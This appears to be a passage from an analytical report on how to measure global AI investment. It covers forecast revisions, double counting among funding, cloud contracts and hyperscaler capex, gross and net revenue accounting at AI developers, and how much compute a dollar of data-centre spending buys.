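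Changes between versions therefore add about ten percentage points a year to the apparent growth. Linking works best when the new items grow about as fast as the old ones, and they don't always. In July, Gartner separated agents that work across several vendors' software from its AI software category and added consumer agents to the forecast, a change that *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026) also describes. Consumer agents account for only $27 million in 2026 but $51.8 billion in 2030. Comparing the two versions' 2026 figures would barely reveal this addition, though it raises the long-term growth rate.

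### Drift without a change in categories

The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending* points out that once a product gains an AI function, however small, its sales move into the AI total. The market for cloud computing grew in the same way. For example, Gartner expected sales of phones with generative AI features to rise from 260 million in 2024 to 559 million in 2026, and their average price to fall from about $940 to $704. People are not buying twice as many phones as they did two years ago, so most of the increase must come from cheaper models that gained AI features and would have sold anyway.

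Including phones and PCs has little effect on Gartner's overall growth rate. Its September forecast shows spending rising by 50% in 2025 and 37% in 2026 with them, and by 57% and 36% without them. Device spending was growing fast because of the relabelling, but spending on servers and software was growing about as fast or faster. A forecaster who leaves devices in will therefore overstate the level of AI spending by about a third without exaggerating its growth. Including devices could distort growth more once server spending slows, because the July forecast still puts devices at $904 billion in 2030, nearly a third of AI infrastructure spending. Since January, Gartner's public tables have counted devices as part of infrastructure, which makes them harder to subtract.

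Revisions can also reflect changed expectations. Gartner's forecast of spending on AI servers in 2026 was $330 billion in September 2025, $422 billion in January and $528 billion in November. Its figure for 2025 rose by only about 6% between the first two forecasts, from $268 billion to $283 billion, so a wider definition can't explain most of the revision. Gartner now expects much faster growth. It first forecast that server spending would rise 23% in 2026, and its latest figure implies a rise of more than 80%.

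Forecasts for later years have moved even more. In July, Gartner expected AI server spending to reach $982 billion in 2030. By November, it expected nearly the same amount, $957 billion, three years earlier, in 2027. Gartner attributes some of the growth to higher memory prices, so the number of servers will grow more slowly than spending. A forecaster who had based a projection of computing power on Gartner's 2030 figure would still have needed to revise it within four months.

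### From four hyperscalers to 21

Lists of hyperscalers vary as much as definitions of AI spending do. Platformonomics counts only Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, because it says no other company spends nearly as much. It criticises Morgan Stanley for a list of 11 that includes IBM, and Synergy Research for a list of 21. Epoch AI counts five. TrendForce calls its nine companies cloud service providers, but Telecompaper calls them hyperscalers in its headline.

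Comparing totals from different lists of companies can badly distort growth estimates. The four companies on the shortest list spent $416 billion in 2025, and TrendForce expects the nine on its list to spend $957 billion in 2026. A forecaster who treats both figures as "hyperscaler capex" will calculate growth of 130%. TrendForce forecasts 106% growth for its nine companies, and the four companies' guidance implies about 75%.

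Adding a small company to the list changes the total much less than adding a large one. Amazon and Microsoft each increased their capex in 2025 by roughly as much as Oracle had spent in its entire history, according to Platformonomics. But small companies can grow quickly, so keeping the list at four can understate growth. Suppose the four companies raise their spending from $400 billion to $700 billion while newcomers go from $20 billion to $140 billion. Total spending doubles, from $420 billion to $840 billion, but spending by the four grows only 75%.

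The best solution is to add the newcomers and recalculate earlier years using the same list of companies. This is easy for listed companies, whose old filings remain public. It is much harder for ByteDance, which is private, so including it makes the list more complete but the figures less certain.

### Market size, funding and commitments

Capital formation is the national accounts' term for investment in new assets such as servers and buildings. It is the part of AI spending that adds computing power, but most well-known estimates measure something else.

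Market size is what customers pay for a group of products, whether or not those products are long-lived assets. In Gartner's latest forecast, AI servers account for 19% of spending in 2026. Infrastructure as a whole accounts for 57%, but this category doesn't match capital formation. It includes phones, which count as household consumption in the national accounts, as well as component chips and rented computing, which usually don't count as capital formation either. It also leaves out data-centre buildings, which do.

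Some of the smaller categories are questionable even as measures of demand. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that customers worldwide would spend $42 billion on renting AI infrastructure in 2026, including $19 billion for training. Anthropic's computing bill for the second quarter was equivalent to about $22 billion a year, and OpenAI paid $16 billion for computing in 2025. Even if OpenAI's bill hadn't grown, the two companies would account for about 90% of Gartner's figure, so the category probably excludes much of what frontier developers rent. Gartner's training figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating frontier training compute.

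Market size can still help a forecaster judge whether AI companies can pay for more chips. If businesses and consumers spend more on models each year, developers can sign larger computing contracts without depending on new investors. For this purpose, a narrow measure such as Menlo's is more useful than Gartner's total, which includes phone purchases that bring no money to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Venture funding follows a different timetable from capital formation. Suppose a developer raises $10 billion in December 2025 and spends $3 billion of it on rented computing in each of the next two years. The funding series records the full $10 billion in 2025, and the cloud company may have bought the chips before the funding round. The Stanford AI Index's wider total is even further from capital formation, because mergers and other deals make up about 40% of it. Funding rounds are more useful as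 a sign of what developers can afford over the next year or two, especially developers with little revenue.

Announced commitments show what companies intend to build if they can pay for it. In October, Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. That is $1.7 trillion a year if the period is five years. In July, Gartner forecast worldwide spending on AI software of only $1.21 trillion in 2030. The comparison is not exact, because the owners can also earn money from advertising and other cloud services, but it suggests that the later years of the announced spending depend on very rapid revenue growth.

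Gartner also warns that owners could face write-downs on more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030 if they keep spending at the current pace. A write-down reduces a chip's value in its owner's accounts, but the chip can still do as much computing as before. If disappointing revenue led to large write-downs, the supply of new chips would probably slow, while developers might be able to rent existing chips for less.

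## When the figures are added up, what is counted twice and what is missed?

Adding up published figures for AI funding, contracts and capex gives a total that is far too high, because it can count the same chips four times, once for each payment in the chain from investor to chip maker. Using only the hyperscalers' capex avoids this but leaves out much of what neoclouds, private companies and Chinese firms buy, so it probably understates how fast AI investment is growing.

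### A ledger for $10 billion

Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for new shares in a frontier developer. The developer signs a five-year contract to rent $8 billion of computing and keeps $2 billion for salaries. To supply the computing, a cloud company spends $1 billion on a building and $5 billion on servers. The server maker pays $4 billion of that $5 billion to a chip maker.

| Transaction | Amount | Series that records it | New buildings and equipment |
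|---|---|---|---|
| Investor buys shares | $10 billion | Databases of funding rounds | None |
| Developer rents computing | $8 billion | Developer's costs, cloud company's revenue | None |
| Cloud company buys a building and servers | $6 billion | Capex | $6 billion |
| Server maker buys chips | $4 billion | Chip maker's revenue | None beyond the servers |
| Total | $28 billion | | $6 billion |

The $28 billion total counts the price of the chips in every row. That price is the chip maker's revenue, and it is also part of the server price, the rent and the investor's payment. Netting removes the repeats by subtracting from each company's sales what it bought to produce them. This leaves $4 billion for the chip maker, $1 billion for the server maker and $1 billion for the builder, which add up to $6 billion, the same as the last column.

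The $6 billion is the right figure only for some questions. The developer raised $10 billion and its computing costs $8 billion, so those are the figures to use for questions about fundraising and computing costs, but $28 billion is not the right figure for any question.

Timing also distorts the total. If the developer pays its rent in equal instalments, capex plus rent comes to $7.6 billion in the first year and $1.6 billion in each of the next four, even though nobody buys equipment after the first year.

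### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Now suppose the investor is the cloud company. It invests $10 billion in the developer and gets $8 billion back as rent. This is circular financing, in which a supplier provides money that its customer spends on the supplier's products. The cloud company still buys $6 billion of buildings and servers, so its capex is as good a guide to computing power as before. But its revenue is less reliable as a measure of demand, because the cloud company supplied the money for the rent.

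Anthropic has several arrangements of this kind. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon about $5 billion under one signed in April. Google may provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. Amazon may provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it credit specifically to pay the rent.

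Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Google and Amazon invested the full $50 billion in their 2026 agreements, that would cover about a fifth of these minimums. Customers and other investors would have to pay for the rest.

Money that a developer raises may also not have reached a supplier yet. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A total that adds Anthropic's funding rounds to its suppliers' capex would therefore include money that Anthropic has not spent.

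Changes in the value of these investments can look like spending too. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $74 billion on paper, more than half of it in notes that convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, such notes produce a paper gain for the investor and a paper loss for Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attributes most of the $80 billion loss Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 to such notes. Excluding that revaluation and some other items, such as pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

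Circular financing can also hide payments. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic and can recover them by reducing what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. If it does, a series based on cash would miss up to $6.2 billion of real transactions.

Nvidia has invested in some of its customers, including CoreWeave. The chips these customers buy are real, so they belong in a count of computing power, but the sales are weaker evidence of lasting demand than sales to other customers.

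Adding hyperscalers' borrowing and share sales to their capex counts more dollars twice than it did two years ago, because hyperscalers increasingly raise outside money to fund their capex. FactSet (2026) calculates that new debt was equivalent to 9% of the five hyperscalers' capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June 2026, over half of it for general purposes such as AI capex.

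### Computing that passes through several companies

Adding rent for computing to capex can count the same servers twice if one company in the total rents from another. Meta began signing large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google's and Oracle's capex already includes the servers they rent to Meta, so adding Meta's rent would count them again.

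Finance leases can cause the same problem within capex. The owner records the equipment when it pays for it, and the tenant records it again when the lease starts if its definition of capex includes finance leases, as Microsoft's does. Microsoft took on $29 billion of finance leases in 2025, equal to 7% of the four largest hyperscalers' capex. All of that could be counted twice in a total that also includes the leased assets' owners, many of which are not hyperscalers. The risk has since fallen. Microsoft's finance leases for April to June 2026 were worth $5.6 billion, and a full year at that rate would be about 3% of the four companies' 2026 capex guidance.

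The clearest example of renting computing onward is at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1's capacity, roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal has since grown, and Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

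At that rate the rent is about $37 billion a year, but it pays for chips that SpaceX's capex already includes, so adding the two would count the chips twice. A count of developers' computing power could also count chips twice by crediting Colossus 1 to both xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) avoids this by excluding computing power that a developer's parent company rents to others.

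Adding an AI company's cloud spending to a chip maker's revenue can also count the same chips twice. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that an "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. If so, part of OpenAI's $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 paid for chips that Nvidia had already sold to cloud companies.

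### Contracts reported as spending

News reports often describe multi-year contracts as money a company is spending. Reported totals for Anthropic range from $269 billion to about $800 billion, though all come from readings of its filings made within about a week.

Sean's $276.2 billion covers only Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A week earlier, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, put the same minimums at $269 billion. Most of the increase was in the minimum owed to Google. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion and says that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that amount. Mowshowitz's total is roughly $800 billion.

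None of these totals shows how much Anthropic has to pay soon. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, puts its longer-term commitments for the year to September 2027 at about $45.8 billion. The table compares that with the totals above and with two more figures from Tully, Anthropic's computing cost for one quarter and the value of the contracts it can't cancel:

| Anthropic's spending on computing | Amount |
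|---|---|
| Actual cost, April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Longer-term commitments due in the year to September 2027 | about $45.8 billion |
| Minimum payments to three cloud companies, up to 2036 | $276.2 billion |
| Contracts that Anthropic can't cancel | about $441 billion |
| All seven contracts | $630 billion |
| Broadest estimate | about $800 billion |

The $45.8 billion leaves out SpaceX's rent, which could add about $37 billion if neither company cancels. Even with that rent, the amount due within a year is about a tenth of the broadest estimate.

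Some of the larger sums may never become payments. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, but from early 2027 either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Another $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or is in agreements that a party can end. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only $4.3 billion of it is due by the end of September 2027. The minimum payments to cloud companies are much firmer. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it generally has to pay the difference, though Sean points out that it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

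OpenAI's total is even less stable. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put its computing commitments through 2030 at $600 billion, after earlier putting them at $1.4 trillion. The revision cut the total by $800 billion, more than the five hyperscalers' trend spending for all of 2026, without reducing the number of working chips.

The same commitment can also appear in both the buyer's and the seller's accounts. Google includes its contract with Anthropic in its cloud backlog, the value of services that customers have ordered but not yet received. Suppliers usually report only their total backlog, so individual deals are hard to identify, and Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the largest are the hardest. Someone who adds Google's backlog to Anthropic's commitments counts the contract twice, and can't easily remove the overlap.

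Growth in commitments is a poor guide to growth in computing. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of commitments it couldn't cancel, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Tully's figure for October 2026 is about eight times as high, while Anthropic's computing bill roughly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026.

### Gross and net revenue

A developer's revenue helps forecasters judge how much computing it can afford, but OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Anthropic uses gross reporting for sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays $100 for a model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales and records only its own share as revenue.

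Accounting rules allow companies to report either gross or net revenue, depending on their role in the sale. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes the principal as the company that controls the relationship with the customer and has to deliver the product. The principal reports gross revenue, while an agent, which only arranges the sale, reports net revenue. Companies with similar businesses can reach different conclusions about their role.

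In late September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the correct figure on OpenAI's own method was about $50 billion. The higher figure included the full value of partner sales because it came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

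Both figures had a legitimate use, but putting the $70 billion into a series of OpenAI's own figures gave the wrong growth rate. In early September OpenAI had said it was on track to exceed $40 billion. Going from $40 billion to $70 billion is a 75% increase, compared with 25% for going to $50 billion.

Switching Anthropic to net reporting would matter much less. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that the switch would lower revenue by about 6–10%. The prospectus supports that range. In 2025 Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales and kept about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar, according to 龙, citing Reuters. The $351 million was just under 8% of Anthropic's total revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

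The effect on OpenAI is so much larger because its partner does more of the work and keeps more of the money. Before 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI recorded 20% of the revenue from Microsoft products that used its models, and Microsoft paid for the computing. Anthropic pays for the computing even when a cloud company makes the sale. Suppose that computing costs $40 for each $100 sale, and that Microsoft recorded its sales in full:

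| Revenue from a $100 sale | Anthropic through Amazon | OpenAI through Microsoft, before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 | $20 |
| Cloud company, from the sale | $16 | $100 |
| Cloud company, from renting computing to the developer | $40 | None |
| Both companies together | $156 | $120 |

The customer pays $100 in both cases. Adding developers' revenue to cloud revenue overstates customer spending, more so for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The best measure of how much computing a developer can afford is what it keeps after paying its partners, which in this example is $84 for Anthropic and $20 for OpenAI. By that measure, most of the extra $20 billion in OpenAI's September figure was never available to spend on computing.

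### Leased buildings and separate companies

Overlaps get more attention than omissions, partly because they are easier to find. The largest measured omission from capex is leased data centres. FactSet finds that the five hyperscalers have about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that don't yet appear as liabilities on their balance sheets. Oracle has the most relative to its size. Its leases run for 15 to 19 years, start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years, and are worth almost three times its 2027 capex guidance.

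The $820 billion is a sum of future lease payments, so it isn't comparable with a year's capex. As a rough conversion, if the payments are spread evenly over 15 years and discounted at 6%, they are worth about $530 billion today. If the leases start evenly over three years, that is about $177 billion a year, or 22% of the nearly $800 billion of capex that the companies' 2026 guidance implies. This is an upper estimate of what capex will miss, because some of these contracts will become finance leases, which Epoch AI's measure includes.

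The effect on estimates of computing power is probably smaller. A hyperscaler that leases an empty data centre still has to buy servers for it, and those purchases count as capex. Capex misses both the building and the chips only when the hyperscaler rents a data centre with servers already installed, for example from CoreWeave.

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana shows how a large project can stay out of capex. The data centres belong to a special-purpose company, which exists only to own them. Platformonomics puts the project's cost at $27 billion and Meta's stake at 20%. Meta has committed to lease the site and records the payments as operating costs. It has also guaranteed the other investors' returns in case it doesn't renew the lease.

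That arrangement leaves Meta with much of an owner's risk, and Platformonomics reports that Meta's auditor doesn't entirely agree that Meta lacks control of the company. If Meta had to put Hyperion on its balance sheet, a data series tracking its assets would jump even if nothing new had been built.

Hyperion's $27 billion is 37% of Meta's 2025 capex, but construction takes several years. Spread over three years, it would be $9 billion a year, or about 1% of what the five hyperscalers would spend in 2026 if the trend continued. Hyperion alone therefore has little effect on the total, although many similar projects would matter. Adding the full $27 billion to Meta's capex would risk counting some of it twice, because Meta contributed assets to the project and may have recorded them as capex when it bought them.

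### Buyers outside the hyperscaler total

Private developers have so far bought little equipment themselves. Anthropic spent $482 million on capex in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, which is less than 0.2% of what the five hyperscalers spent. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that the contracted capacity is on other companies' balance sheets. A series that covers enough companies should therefore include most of the investment behind those leases, but under the suppliers' names.

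This could change soon. Tully reports that Anthropic plans to buy the chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and Forlini reports that it also plans data centres of its own. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so for a $50 billion project, $40 billion of capex could move from a cloud company to Anthropic. Hyperscaler capex would then appear to slow even if data centre construction continued at the same pace.

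The five-company series leaves out SpaceX's main data centres, Colossus 1 and 2, which SpaceX already owns. They had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's running AI chips if chips take three months to install. According to Epoch AI, xAI aims to expand Colossus 2 alone to around 1.4 million H100e, so the omission will probably grow in absolute terms.

Neoclouds are probably a larger omission, but a total for them is hard to find. Nvidia's sales give a rough upper limit. Its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, so if these are hyperscalers, at most about half comes from everyone else, including neoclouds, private developers and governments. The true share is lower because some of the remaining buyers are server makers that supply hyperscalers. This group's share of all AI chips is lower still, because Google and Amazon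 also use many chips they designed themselves.

To estimate Chinese companies' spending, one can subtract the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from TrendForce's nine-company total for 2025, which leaves $49–84 billion. Oracle probably spent around $32 billion of that, leaving $17–52 billion for ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, or about 4–12% of what the five hyperscalers spent. The estimate is crude because it depends on small differences between large numbers, and it leaves out every other Chinese buyer, including the state.

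Government projects are the least visible part of AI investment. Chip makers' revenue figures include government purchases but don't identify them, and the business investment series in the American national accounts leave them out. Some government spending is also secret. Forecasters can't yet put a defensible number on this category, which is a reason for a wider margin of error.

### Which way the errors point

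Totals that add funding, commitments, revenue and capex overstate investment. The overstatement is growing because commitments have risen much faster than payments, suppliers are financing more of their customers, and hyperscalers are borrowing more. In the ledger, the sum of all transactions was nearly five times the new investment. Real totals can overstate new investment by even more when they include contracts that run into the 2030s.

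For hyperscaler capex the answer is less obvious, because its errors partly cancel out:

| Error in five-company capex | Effect on estimated AI investment | Rough size | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes non-AI spending | Too high | 20–50% of capex | Shrinking as a share |
| Leaves out leased data centres | Too low | Up to 22% of 2026 capex, once the leases start | Growing |
| Leaves out four Chinese companies | Too low | 4–12% of 2025 capex | Probably growing |
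| Leaves out SpaceX | Too low | About 3% of running chips at the end of 2025 | Probably growing in absolute terms |
| Leaves out neoclouds and other private buyers | Too low | Unknown, but less than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales | Probably growing |
| Leaves out government projects | Too low | Unknown | Unclear |

Capex is probably too high as an estimate of the level of worldwide AI investment if the AI share of capex is near 50%, and probably too low if the share is near 80%, because the AI investment it omits would then exceed the non-AI spending it includes.

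The bias in the growth rate is clearer. Hyperscaler capex understates growth in AI investment because the error that makes capex too high is shrinking while several that make it too low are growing. Suppose hyperscaler capex rises from $450 billion to $770 billion while its AI share rises from 60% to 70%, and other buyers' AI investment rises from $100 billion to $200 billion. Total AI investment roughly doubles, from $370 billion to $739 billion, but hyperscaler capex grows by only 71%.

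The size of the gap depends on these inputs, which are guesses. If other hyperscalers moved from leasing towards buying, as Microsoft has done, cash capex could overstate growth for a while, reversing the bias.

### Rules for combining series

1. Add only payments of the same kind. Amazon's capex can go with Google's capex, but not with Anthropic's rent or Nvidia's revenue.
2. Assign each building and chip to its owner when measuring investment, and to its user when measuring a developer's computing power. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceX in one total and to Anthropic in the other.
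3. Before adding neoclouds and landlords to a hyperscaler total, subtract the hyperscalers' finance leases with those companies. If the filings don't identify the landlords, calculate the total with and without all finance leases and report both.
4. Put commitments in the years when payments are due, and keep minimum payments separate from maximum and conditional ones.
5. Convert revenue to the same basis, gross or net, before comparing developers or calculating growth.
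6. When a company such as SpaceX begins to publish accounts, add its earlier spending too, or start a new series. Otherwise its arrival will look like growth.
7. Compare the result with chip sales, which include most of the buyers that capex misses. If chip sales grow much faster than measured capex for several quarters, the likeliest explanations are a shift in spending towards chips and growth among buyers outside the total.

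## How much computing power does a dollar of investment buy?

A billion dollars spent on the kind of AI data centre companies were building in 2025 bought roughly 31,000 H100e, along with the building and its power equipment. The rate changes from year to year, and it improved enough in 2025 that computing power roughly tripled while capital expenditure grew by about 70%. In 2026 memory prices have risen sharply, and higher prices probably account for a quarter to a third of the growth in the largest hyperscalers' spending.

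### From a gigawatt to H100-equivalents

Analysts often quote data-centre costs per gigawatt (GW), because power limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per GW of server power, the power the servers themselves can draw. Of this, $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

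The research firm Bernstein has published a finer breakdown. Techflie (2025) reports its estimate that 39% of the total goes on GPUs, and *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives its shares for power equipment and cooling. Applying those shares to Epoch AI's total gives this approximate bill:

| Part of the data centre | Share | Cost per GW of server power |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | $17.2 billion |
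| Networking, storage and the rest of the servers | 29% | $12.8 billion |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | 15% | $6.6 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.8 billion |
| Building, land and other costs | 13% | $5.6 billion |

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the networking cost. From August to October 2025, Nvidia sold $8.2 billion of networking equipment and $43.0 billion of computing products, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. That is 19 cents of networking for each dollar of computing, or about $3 billion per GW, not counting other companies' switches and cables.

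To convert dollars to computing power, suppose the site uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kilowatts. Nvidia rates each chip at roughly 2.5 times the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the measure Epoch AI uses for H100 equivalents (H100e).

> 1 GW / 130 kW ≈ 7,700 racks
>
> 7,700 × 72 ≈ 554,000 chips
>
> 554,000 × 2.5 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

The chips then cost about $31,000 each, or $12,400 per H100e. Including the rest of the data centre raises the cost to about $32,000 per H100e, so for every dollar on AI chips, a buyer spends roughly $1.56 on the rest of the data centre. In the formula at the start, a dollar of data-centre spending therefore buys about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second.

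Microsoft's Fairwater site offers a rough check. Epoch AI expects it to cost more than $100 billion and reach about 5 million H100e, or at least $20,000 per H100e. A lower cost makes sense because Fairwater won't be fully operational until September 2027, and its later chips should be better than the GB200.

The most common mistake in this calculation is to confuse facility power with server power. Companies often announce a site's total facility power, which includes cooling and electrical losses and is typically about 1.3 times the server power. Epoch AI puts the cost per GW of facility power closer to $30 billion, so multiplying announced facility power by $44 billion would overstate the cost by almost half. Bernstein's total of $35 billion per GW would fit well with Epoch AI's figures if Bernstein means facility power.

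Running costs add little. Epoch AI also models the annual cost of a 1 GW site full of GB200 racks, spreading the purchase price over the life of the equipment, and gets $8.5 billion, or about $6,100 per H100e (70 cents an hour). Electricity is only about $0.6 billion of the total, on the model's assumptions about prices and usage. The life of the servers matters far more. The annual cost is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

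### Why computing power tripled in 2025

The growth in computing bought each year has three parts:

> growth in computing bought = growth in capex × growth in the chips' share of capex × growth in computing per chip dollar

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100e in 2025 as in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026 was 75% higher than a year earlier, which is close to the growth in capex. The share of capex going to Nvidia therefore can't have changed much, and nearly all the remaining growth must have come from more computing per dollar:

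> 3 / 1.75 ≈ 1.7

A gain of 70% in one year is far above the long-run rate of roughly 30%. Nvidia was replacing its Hopper chips, such as the H100, with the newer Blackwell generation, such as the GB200. The H100 cost about $25,000, according to Epoch AI, so the GB200's estimated price of $12,400 per H100e implies that the new generation roughly halved the price of computing. By the end of the year, one Blackwell chip, the B300, made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

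The year before, computing power had grown about as fast, but because customers spent more on chips. Epoch AI's sales table shows Nvidia selling about 0.9 million H100s and H200s in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024. The two chips have the same rated speed, and the table gives them the same price throughout, so customers paid about three times as much for three times the computing power. They did this without tripling their capex by moving spending towards AI chips. Nvidia's estimated share of Microsoft's and Meta's capex grew rapidly through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024.

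A forecaster who fitted a fixed ratio of computing to capex over these two years would have found a trend that looked stable but had two unrelated causes, neither of which can continue at that pace. The chips' share of capex can rise only so far, and a new chip generation halves the price of computing only when it replaces the old one. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports a steadier long-run split from Epoch AI's study of 500 AI supercomputers, in which the number of chips and performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. But performance per chip overstates the gain per dollar, since newer chips usually cost more.

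If annual purchases of computing power triple every year, the stock in service also triples every year, and about two thirds of it is less than a year old. The stock would grow at a different rate from purchases only if the growth rate of purchases changed.

### Memory prices

Servers need large amounts of ordinary memory (DRAM) and flash storage as well as AI chips. DRAMeXchange's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimate that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025. TrendForce expects them to rise about another 270% in 2026, which would bring them to six times their mid-2025 level by the end of the year. Flash drives for servers would cost about four and a half times as much as in mid-2025. Carollo and colleagues find that price rises linked to AI, including those for memory, have raised US headline inflation.

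Most of the increase in server DRAM prices came in the first half of 2026. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives TrendForce's quarterly price figures for DDR5, the main type of server DRAM. Prices rose 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53–58% in the second, and TrendForce expected rises of 13–18% in the third and 3–8% in the fourth. On average, server DRAM costs about four times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

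AI chips contain a different kind of memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to TrendForce, the contract price of the newest version, HBM4, is flat through 2026. But HBM prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027, so AI chips may become more expensive just as price rises slow for the rest of the server.

TrendForce also estimates that memory and flash will take 47% of large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares are hard to believe. TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, and 68% of that is more than $1 trillion. But EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects revenue for the whole server market to be just above $1 trillion that year. The nine companies' spending on memory can't equal nearly all of that revenue, because it also includes the price of processors.

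The companies' own figures are much lower. In April Microsoft expected higher prices for memory and other components to account for about $25 billion of its $190 billion 2026 capex (SiliconANGLE, 2026), or 13%. *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the whole of its July increase, roughly $20 billion, to memory. That is 9% of Amazon's new total, and it excludes any price rises Amazon had already allowed for in its first plan.

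### Chip makers' margins

Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after paying the direct cost of its products. At that margin, a $31,000 chip costs under $8,000 to make. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, Nvidia would sell the same chip for about $15,500, and a GW of data centre capacity would cost roughly a fifth less. A dollar of investment would then buy about a quarter more computing power without any technical progress.

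So far this hasn't happened. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives 74.8% for a year later. A stable margin doesn't affect the growth rate of computing per dollar. But Nvidia expects 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If selling prices stayed the same, Nvidia's costs would have to rise by more than a tenth to produce that margin, which suggests it is absorbing some of the rise in component prices.

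Buyers can also avoid the margin by designing their own chips. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e costs the company about $4,100 and is rated at 0.93 of an H100, or about $4,400 per H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 costs about $5,900 per H100e. Google still has to pay for servers, networks and buildings, and Epoch AI thinks Google's total TPU-related capex is several times the cost of the chips. The saving on a finished data centre is therefore much smaller than the chip costs suggest, but still large enough for a shift towards custom chips to raise computing power per dollar noticeably.

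That shift may already be visible in Nvidia's share of spending. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was 26.8 cents for every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. The fall could reflect a move to custom chips, which would mean more computing per dollar, but it could also reflect higher memory prices or more spending on buildings, which would mean less. The ratio alone is therefore weak evidence about capacity.

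### Buildings, prepayments and installation

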